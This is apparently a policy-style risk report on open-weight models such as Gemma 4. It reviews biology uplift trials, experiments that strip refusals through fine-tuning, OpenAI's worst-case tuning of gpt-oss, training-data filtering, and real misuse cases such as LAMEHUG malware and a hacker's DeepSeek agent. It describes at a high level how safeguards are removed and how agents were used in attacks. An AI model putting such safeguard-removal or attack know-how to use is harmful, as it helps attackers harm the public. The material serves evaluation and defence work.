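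A Gemma-class model should take longer to reach GLM-5.3's level without special training. Closed models reached that level on Epoch AI's cyber index in April 2026. If small models trail closed ones by eight months to a year and a half, as general benchmarks suggest, one that runs on a gaming graphics card would match GLM-5.3 between December 2026 and October 2027. The later part of that period seems more likely, because building exploits takes long stretches of agentic work, which small models have usually been worst at.

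Evaluators could replace most of this guesswork by testing Gemma 4 31B on ExploitBench, both as Google released it and after some training in hacking. The benchmark is public and the model runs on one graphics card, so a university group could do this for very little money.

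## Biology and chemistry tests, and trials with people

Tests of biological and chemical ability use substitutes for dangerous work, from multiple-choice questions to weeks of harmless laboratory tasks. Models have outscored virologists on written troubleshooting questions since early 2025. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with access to such models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than beginners with only the internet.

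Most of this research used closed models. It is still relevant to open ones, because the leading open models of 2026 score higher on general benchmarks than the models in that trial, and the best Gemma-class models roughly match some of the trial's models.

### What each kind of test can establish

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to run. A well-known public one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) from 2024, covers background knowledge in biology, chemistry and hacking that would be useful for weapons work. A high score mostly shows that the model has learnt facts a person could look up.

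The Virology Capabilities Test is harder to pass by looking things up. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed its 322 questions, which are about why an experiment failed and what to change next time. People usually learn this by working in a lab. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts scored an average of 22% on portions of the test. The latest models scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

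The experts' score looks low partly because the marking is strict. Each question has several statements, and a test-taker has to pick all the correct ones to get any credit. With five statements there are 32 possible answers, so guessing would score about 3%. Experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't ask colleagues.

Long-form tasks ask for a complete laboratory protocol or attack plan, which specialists then grade. AISI reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write such protocols for assembling viruses and bacteria. These tasks test whether a model can combine the steps into a complete plan, but a plan that looks sound to a specialist may still fail in practice. Good instruction may not lead to a better plan, as the chemical part of the Amazon trial showed.

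Randomized trials measure uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, then compare the two groups. Trials in a laboratory also test skills that no written test can, such as keeping cells free of contamination.

Laboratory trials are slow to run but can cost less than a benchmark. The largest one took a team of four more than a year. METR (2026), whose researcher helped to lead it, puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

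### Novices with models beat experts on paper

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) measured how much models help novices with eight sets of written and computer-based problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills typically did one longer task each. Participants with models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.

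On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with models, which was higher than the experts' score. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts scored 31.0%. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, still below the experts' 32.5%.

Zhang and colleagues report that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate overall (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is an odds ratio, which slightly exaggerates the change. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The effect is still large, although the results on the written questions come from only ten people.

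Models gave no clear benefit on one long virology task, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result less reliable. Even so, it suggests that models help in the other tasks partly by helping people find the right literature, and that they add less for someone who already has it.

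On most of the tests, models working alone did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score. The novices evidently failed to get the models' best answers or rejected correct ones. This problem is worse in a laboratory, because the model can't do the work itself.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest hands-on trial so far. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. The few earlier hands-on studies were pilots with ten people or fewer, brief, or both.

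The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many of them knew some theory. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to use models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions without teaching, written protocols or advice from other people, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

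People in the model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 from the start, and GPT-5 from August 7. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. This makes the trial a better guide to open models, which people can run without such filters.

The tasks represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers chose harmless materials that didn't fit together into a single product. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants also had to pipette small volumes accurately and measure the amount of RNA in a sample. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

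The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models and five without did so. In the table, the ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, so 1 means no difference. P is the probability of a result at least this favorable to models if the models made no difference.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) | P |
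|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |

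None of these differences is statistically significant. The strongest sign of a benefit is in growing cells, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the others, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But the team didn't correct for testing several tasks. If models made no difference, at least one of five independent tasks would still produce a P value that low about 12% of the time.

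Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which they hadn't planned beforehand. They estimated that AI models multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI models help at all.

People with models also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked at a higher rate than people without them. The team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports 16 of 17 steps and describes a positive trend. Both counts make the evidence look stronger than it is, because nobody can complete a later step in a task without completing the earlier ones, so a small lead at the start carries over to the later steps.

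### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The tasks were much harder than expected. The team had assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The forecasts, 12% without models and 27% with them, were lower than the team's assumptions but still far too high.

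The trial found no significant difference, but with only nine successes in total, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. If models doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like this would detect an effect of that size only 36% of the time.

The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9.9 percentage points in favor of the internet to 6.9 in favor of models, which excludes the 15-point gain forecasters expected. METR reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

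The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers of the tested models, helped fund the trial. Those developers might well prefer a finding of little uplift. But the team registered its main outcome and analysis plan before it knew who was in which group, which left little room to bias the result.

The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as buying materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate steps into one project. The DNA task was also simpler than in real research. The nine people who completed the core tasks therefore hadn't shown that they could make a virus from start to finish. But the time limits made the trial harder than real life. Participants had eight weeks and couldn't study outside the sessions, whereas an attacker could take a year.

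### Why the written and laboratory results differ

One common explanation is tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions have been available for decades and the hard part is carrying them out. Biologists learn by watching someone experienced and by failing repeatedly under supervision. Even pipetting sometimes takes students more than 50 attempts, according to Olvera.

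The trial gives this explanation some support. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows how to hold and move things. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access increasingly believed that models would have helped.

Lack of manual skill can't explain the whole result. Around 80% of these beginners passed a demanding pipetting test, and the typical participant who passed needed eight attempts without models and five with them. More than half of the internet-only group learnt to keep human cells alive, which also takes practice. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty is choosing the right fragments and reagents. Good written advice should help most with this kind of problem, yet it was the only task where people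 with models did slightly worse than the internet-only group.

Participants with models requested materials for the DNA task sooner than those without, but were no faster at requesting the right ones. Joe Torres, who helped to lead the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents an analysis by SecureBio and the think tank RAND of participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them.

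This explanation matters more than the others for judging newer models. If a lack of manual skill were the only obstacle, better models would help little until they could teach that skill. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models should help more, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Novices using them might still fail, because the trial's participants faced both problems.

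Many participants may also have used the models poorly. The experts who write benchmark questions describe the problem precisely, but a beginner may not notice the details that matter or recognise a wrong answer. Four in ten of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of unhealthy cells can be more useful than a description. However, heavier use would probably not have been enough, since people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

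The trial doesn't cover trained biologists. They might get more out of a model, because they can spot errors and ask better questions, but they also need less help to begin with, so their uplift could be larger or smaller than that of the people in the trial. METR regards studies of expert teams as essential but much harder to run, partly because experts are difficult to recruit.

SecureBio's staff disagree with Olvera about how much inexperience limits biological misuse. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial supports their view for pipetting and growing cells, which most beginners managed within weeks, but supports Olvera's for complete projects, since only 6% of participants finished all three core tasks.

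### Leading open models have passed the models in the trial

Outside evaluators have tested the biology skills of at least two leading open models from 2026. In an independent safety evaluation, Kimi K2.5 showed dual-use abilities (those useful for both legitimate research and weapons work) similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and it refused fewer requests. Both closed models came out after the laboratory trial ended.

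The Next Web reports that in SaferAI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, which would also place it ahead of the models from mid-2025. It refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, which seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that it blocks some sensitive biology questions. The results probably differ because the two evaluators asked for different things. The model's refusals in hacking also depended on how openly malicious the request was.

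These results make the trial's main finding a poor guide to what the leading open models can do. A novice with GLM-5.2 would probably get better advice than the participants did, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models. It is safest to assume that the uplift is somewhat larger than in 2025, but nobody knows by how much, because higher scores on written tests did not predict the first trial's result.

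Some evaluators couldn't rule out danger even for earlier models. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) couldn't rule out that most of the models it tested belonged in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risks, the middle of three levels. It said that firmer claims would need more detailed study. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons.

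### Gemma-class models are close to the models in the trial

Google rated the weapons knowledge of its Gemma models only up to Gemma 3, and it published no scores with those ratings. It also hasn't published Gemma 4 results on WMDP or the Virology Capabilities Test, so an estimate for Gemma 4 has to start from general benchmarks.

On those, the best Gemma-class models roughly match o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 at its lowest setting, all of which the trial's participants could use. METR notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Gemma 4 31B would therefore probably score at least as well as the average expert on the Virology Capabilities Test, which means above 20%.

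Gemma 4 could do worse, because virology depends on many obscure facts and a small model has less room to store them. Its ability to reason at length helps on general benchmarks, but reasoning can't recover a detail the model never learnt. A user could partly make up for this by giving the model the relevant papers or training it further on biology.

The laboratory trial is thus better evidence about Gemma 4 than about any leading open model. If Gemma 4 is about as helpful as the models in the trial, it would give beginners a modest advantage in some laboratory tasks but would be very unlikely to enable most of them to complete the core ones. The smaller Gemma models should help even less. This applies to beginners using Gemma 4 as Google released it.

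Whether that counts as failing an absolute standard depends on whether evaluators must demonstrate danger or developers must demonstrate safety. The trial didn't show as much help for novices as OpenAI's High threshold requires, so a model at this level would pass if the burden were on evaluators. But OpenAI and other developers added safeguards to models of the same generation because they couldn't demonstrate safety, and Gemma 4 31B might fail by that rule. On a marginal standard it would almost certainly pass, since anyone can already download larger models that give better advice.

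Results from a trial of closed models can also come in time to inform decisions about small open ones. Hong and colleagues published their results nearly eight months after the trial began and six weeks before Google released Gemma 4. The results came too late for the leading open models, because GLM-4.7 had already matched GPT-5's medium setting on general benchmarks in December 2025.

METR proposes running laboratory trials about every six months, with quicker benchmark tests in between. If a trial finds a problem, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. METR accepts that this doesn't work for releases that nobody can roll back. A developer of a leading open model would have to wait for the trial results before publishing the weights, and by then a competitor might well have released something better.

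## What open models can do once their safeguards are removed

Most of the test results so far are for open models as released, but a malicious user will probably start by removing the refusals. Experiments show that refusals are easy to remove from both small and large models. Extra training can also add some dangerous ability, though how much depends on the subject and on who does the training. The most durable safeguard so far is keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

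### Why a refusal rate is only a lower bound

If a developer reports that its closed model answers 3% of harmful requests, that figure is a reasonable first estimate of what an ordinary user can get, because the developer keeps the safeguards running. For an open model, 3% is only a minimum, because someone can remove the refusals and ask again. The answers will then be as good as the model's knowledge allows.

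Many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But one professional team can remove them and publish the result for ordinary users to download, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already altered thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards.

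Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive further training, with little success. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences withstood only several hundred training steps (small adjustments of the weights) when outsiders attacked them. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Tse and colleagues therefore consider a worst-case test necessary before an open release, in which the developer alters its own model as a capable attacker would and then measures what the model can do. They also want lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. They treat the test result as an upper bound on the danger, but it is a lower bound, because a later attacker may have better data or tools. It is still a much more useful lower bound than a refusal rate.

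Many companies let customers fine-tune closed models through a paid service, and researchers have used such services to remove safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) therefore concludes that restricting open weights addresses only part of the problem. However, a company can screen what customers submit to its service, or close the service.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested the worst case by trying to make the larger version, with about 120 billion parameters, as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but lacked the means to train a similar model from scratch.

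The researchers easily removed almost all of the model's refusals without lowering its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained it further in biology with access to a web browser, using data that a novice would probably have struggled to put together.

A refusal rate can be misleading about a model's abilities. On one biology test, made up of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, human experts score about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the altered model scored higher than the experts.

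The researchers compared the altered model with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
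| Long-form threat questions | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Average of four SecureBio tests | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek; the other two not tested |

The altered model was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had built training data specifically for that task.

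OpenAI argued that gpt-oss was below its High level because the altered model was no better overall than o3, which the company had already judged to be below High in both biology and hacking. That argument holds only if OpenAI was right about o3. The margin in biology was also thin, because in July 2025 OpenAI had begun treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

The marginal standard also supported the release. On most of the biology tests, people could already download a model that scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to publicly available biological capabilities but wouldn't substantially advance them. That finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

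But OpenAI gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, so its comparison understates what an attacker could get out of the rival models, as the researchers acknowledge. This strengthens the case for releasing gpt-oss, since its lead would probably shrink if the others had the same training. It also means that the open models already in circulation were more dangerous than their scores suggest, and OpenAI didn't measure by how much. On the troubleshooting test, though, gpt-oss beat the other open models even before the extra training.

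The extra training hardly helped with hacking. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The altered model did slightly better on those than the original, but the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. None of the models succeeded without hints on five simulated networks, four of which OpenAI rated as easy.

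gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up too early on approaches that might have worked. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

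This result doesn't hold for open models in general, since further training alone more than doubled GLM's exploit-building score a year later. Z.ai started from a stronger model, and OpenAI's training set had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The outcome of a worst-case test therefore depends heavily on how well the testers train the model.

Time was another limit, because OpenAI worked to a deadline that an attacker would not have. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method and made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

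OpenAI's results are only limited reassurance about Gemma. The smaller, Gemma-class version of gpt-oss is presumably less dangerous than the one OpenAI tested. But the best Gemma-class models of 2026 roughly match o3 on general benchmarks without any modification. With the same biology training, Gemma 4 31B might well do better than o3, and OpenAI's argument would not apply. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. Google has not published a comparable test of Gemma 4.

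### How the effect changes with size

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, compared models of very different sizes before and after removing their safeguards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. They defined a model's "effective dangerous capability" as

accuracy × compliance

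Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right on the multiple-choice test WMDP. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests it answers, as judged by another AI model. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives a score, and the safety gap is the difference in that score before and after the safeguards are removed.

Qwen 2.5 32B, the model closest in size to Gemma 4 31B, got 81% of the biology questions right. As released, it answered 20% of the harmful biology requests, so its effective capability was 0.81 × 0.20, or 0.16. With its safeguards removed, it answered practically all of them and its accuracy didn't change, so its effective capability rose to 0.81. The safety gap is the difference between the two, 0.65.

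The table gives the same calculation for ten models, using the removal technique that raised each model's compliance the most.

| Model | Accuracy in biology, as released | Effective capability, as released | Effective capability, safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 0.02 | 0.56 |
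| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| **Qwen 2.5 32B** | **81%** | **0.16** | **0.81** |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84% | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 0.03 | 0.68 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger, but their results clearly support this only for the small models. The smallest Qwen has no gap because it answered most harmful requests even before its safeguards were removed. The gap is about 0.65 for both Qwen 32B and Qwen 72B, so by this measure it stops growing at around the size of the largest Gemma. The 405B model scores lower after its safeguards are removed only because the researchers couldn't get the most effective technique to work on it.

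Mid-sized models already know most of the facts that WMDP tests, and the measure can't go above 1. It also leaves out the long, practical tasks on which larger models pull ahead. A score of 0.81 therefore doesn't show that a 32-billion-parameter model is about as dangerous as one several times its size. The test also overstates what the smallest models know. In a study of filtered training data, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, so the smallest Qwen's 51% is little evidence of knowledge.

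The formula also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as the harmless ones in WMDP. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the formula overstates the danger if the model is less accurate on the dangerous ones.

Removing a model's safeguards doesn't have to make it worse at other things. One technique typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but another had almost no effect. With the second technique, Qwen 2.5 32B's quality score fell from 95% to 94%.

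People can also remove safeguards by accident. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B further on a set of safe responses, its compliance with harmful biology requests rose from practically zero to 86%, even though many of those responses were refusals. A company that adapts an open model for customer service could publish an unsafe version without knowing it.

All of these models date from 2024. Gemma 4 31B is much better at science than the Gemma models of that period, so without its safeguards it would probably score at least as high as Qwen 2.5 32B did. Active Site's laboratory trial is a better guide than this score to how much a model would help beginners, and it found no significant benefit even with the safety filters off. Neither study tested a model with extra training in biology.

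### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, which is why removing refusals is so effective. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered.

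The filter worked in two stages. A word search first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. A small AI model then read the flagged documents and decided which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. A stricter version removed everything the word search flagged, which was 8% to 9% of all documents.

The filtered models scored far lower on questions about biological threats, and on the harder of two question formats they did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text covering the missing material. Scores stayed low, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. Further training on harmless material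 quickly undid those added safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

The attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, so computing power wouldn't stop a determined attacker from going further. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data could be harder to get. WMDP's questions and accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to produce, and those are fairly harmless. Dangerous material should be harder to collect, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

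Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies, for instance through a web search. When the researchers supplied such information and also trained the model further, none of the defences they tested held. They argue that the model adds little in such cases, because the person could read the same document. That argument is less convincing when the document is a paper a novice couldn't follow. A model with knowledge of the field may also be better at finding the right paper, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

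The models in the experiment were also weak. The researchers trained the unfiltered version only until it reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, roughly the score of the smallest Qwen in FAR.AI's study. Some evidence suggests that filtering works better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford found this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, which is still far smaller than Gemma 4 31B.

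**Cutting biology data didn't work for gpt-oss.** OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the model's training data and roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources. Wallace and colleagues expected gpt-oss to be worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way. When they compared the two, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict.

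Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the details of filtering matter. OpenAI only halved the amount of text on the subject, which still leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of it. OpenAI's comparison is therefore weak evidence against thorough filtering, though it shows that a developer can't assume its filter worked without testing the finished model.

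Filtering may also fail in specialised biology models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attackers may be able to recover the missing abilities through further training.

Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking because much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is precise facts found in a small share of documents. A developer can remove those documents and still train a model that is good at programming, law or history. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for this kind of knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can learn from almost any text.

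Hacking depends much more on general skill. A model that can read a program, spot a mistake and test a fix already has most of what it needs to exploit that mistake. Defenders need the same knowledge of vulnerabilities as attackers. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones. Even a model that had never read about hacking could learn much of it by practising, as GLM did. A developer who filtered out enough code to prevent this would probably end up with a model few programmers wanted.

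Filtering Gemma's training data could therefore reduce the biological risk without doing much about hacking. Google and other developers have mentioned filtering out harmful content, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none has given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked that the filter worked. So outsiders can't tell how much dangerous biological knowledge remains in a Gemma model once its refusals are gone.

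## Recorded misuse of open models

Spies and criminals have used open-weight models in real attacks, mostly to do familiar things faster. The clearest case involving a Gemma-sized language model is from July 2025, and in autumn 2026 officials began to warn regularly about attacks with larger open models. A major terrorist attack that depended on AI was still hypothetical that October, when *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) made nine predictions about how the first one might happen.

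In each case, it matters whether the attackers downloaded the model or used it through an online service. Many companies run open models for paying customers and can cut off an attacker much as OpenAI or Anthropic can, but nobody can cut off an attacker who runs a downloaded copy. The table lists the incidents by how firmly each is linked to a particular model, starting with the firmest.

| Case | Open model | Where it ran | Recorded effect |
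|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG malware, July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | Hugging Face's online service | Theft of documents |
| PromptLock ransomware, August 2025 | gpt-oss, 20 billion parameters | A university laboratory | None |
| A hacker in Zhuhai, China, May 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's online service | None from the attacks DeepSeek ran |
| ARTEX attacks, from August 2026 | Mostly DeepSeek Flash | Probably online services | Break-ins and data theft |
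| Russian hackers' retrained models, reported in November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Gemma-sized models

On July 10, 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found that hackers were emailing government bodies a program disguised as a ministry document. The program, LAMEHUG, used a Qwen model on Hugging Face to write commands for collecting documents and information about the infected computer. According to MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues hackers' tools, LAMEHUG then ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers' servers.

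Nobody disputes which model the malware used, but the attackers' identity is less certain. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that CERT-UA had "a moderate level of confidence" that they belonged to APT28, a Russian hacking group. Google called this the first malware it had seen querying a language model in a live operation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a wider shift from hackers using AI to save time to hackers building it into their malware.

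Qwen's contribution was modest, since any competent programmer can write a few Windows commands and a state hacking group could have put fixed ones in the program. Commands that vary may be harder for antivirus software to recognise, but the malware depended on a service that Hugging Face could cut off. The attackers could have avoided that dependence by running Qwen on their own server.

A month later, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. The ransomware, called PromptLock, contained written instructions that gpt-oss-20b turned into attack code. Two days later, ESET learnt that doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues had built it for a study, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock"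 ransomware* reports that the researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site that scans files for malware, without clearly marking it as academic work. ESET then reclassified it as a proof of concept, The Hacker News (2025) reported.

PromptLock is a capability test and shouldn't be counted as an attack. The study behind it, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), concluded that such attacks are viable "even with modest open-weight models". But the prototype didn't try to spread through a network, maintain its access or use advanced methods of avoiding detection, and it didn't work outside the laboratory.

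An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes an attacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague instructions and let them work out most of the attack. It predicts that the same person could now do this with a small model, Qwen 3.6, running locally. That may be true for poorly defended targets. But the open model that matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short hacking tasks was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is far too large to run on a home computer.

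The worst recorded harm from small open models comes from image generators. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, reported in 2023 that offenders were downloading open image models and producing such material on their own computers. Some had trained the models further on pictures of real victims. These models run on an ordinary gaming graphics card, so offenders could modify them in private and use them for serious harm, as safety researchers fear. This is little evidence of whether Gemma, which produces text, could help with hacking or weapons. The abuse also came to light because offenders shared the images, but someone who uses a text model to plan a break-in has no reason to publish the conversation.

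### A hacker who left the door open

The most detailed record of an open model attacking real targets comes from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A Chinese-speaking hacker connected DeepSeek to an agent program and let it choose targets and attack them. In a session on May 7, 2026, DeepSeek looked for software with publicly known flaws, downloaded exploits others had published and searched for exposed systems.

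DeepSeek did not break into any systems. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 Chinese systems that a search had found running one product. Three had vulnerable versions, but the exploit needed a form that anyone could use without logging in, and none of the three had one. Working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 still thinks the AI came close, since targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable.

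Unit 42 knows all this only because the agent accidentally published the hacker's files. When told to start a file server, the agent started it in the hacker's home directory, which exposed the session logs, access keys and lists of targets.

The hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own online service, so this campaign didn't need open weights. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the same campaign. DeepSeek could also have refused requests and disabled the hacker's account. Unit 42 thinks the hacker probably settled on DeepSeek because it was the most permissive option.

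The OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports security researchers' finding that Chinese hackers had more than doubled their volume of attacks by using DeepSeek. The entry also mentions Claude Code and ChatGPT, so open models may not account for the whole increase. Successful attacks may not have increased as much.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

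Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, attackers were combining cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI services with automated penetration-testing tools, which security staff use to find a network's weaknesses by attacking it. Some of these attacks broke into systems or knocked services offline.

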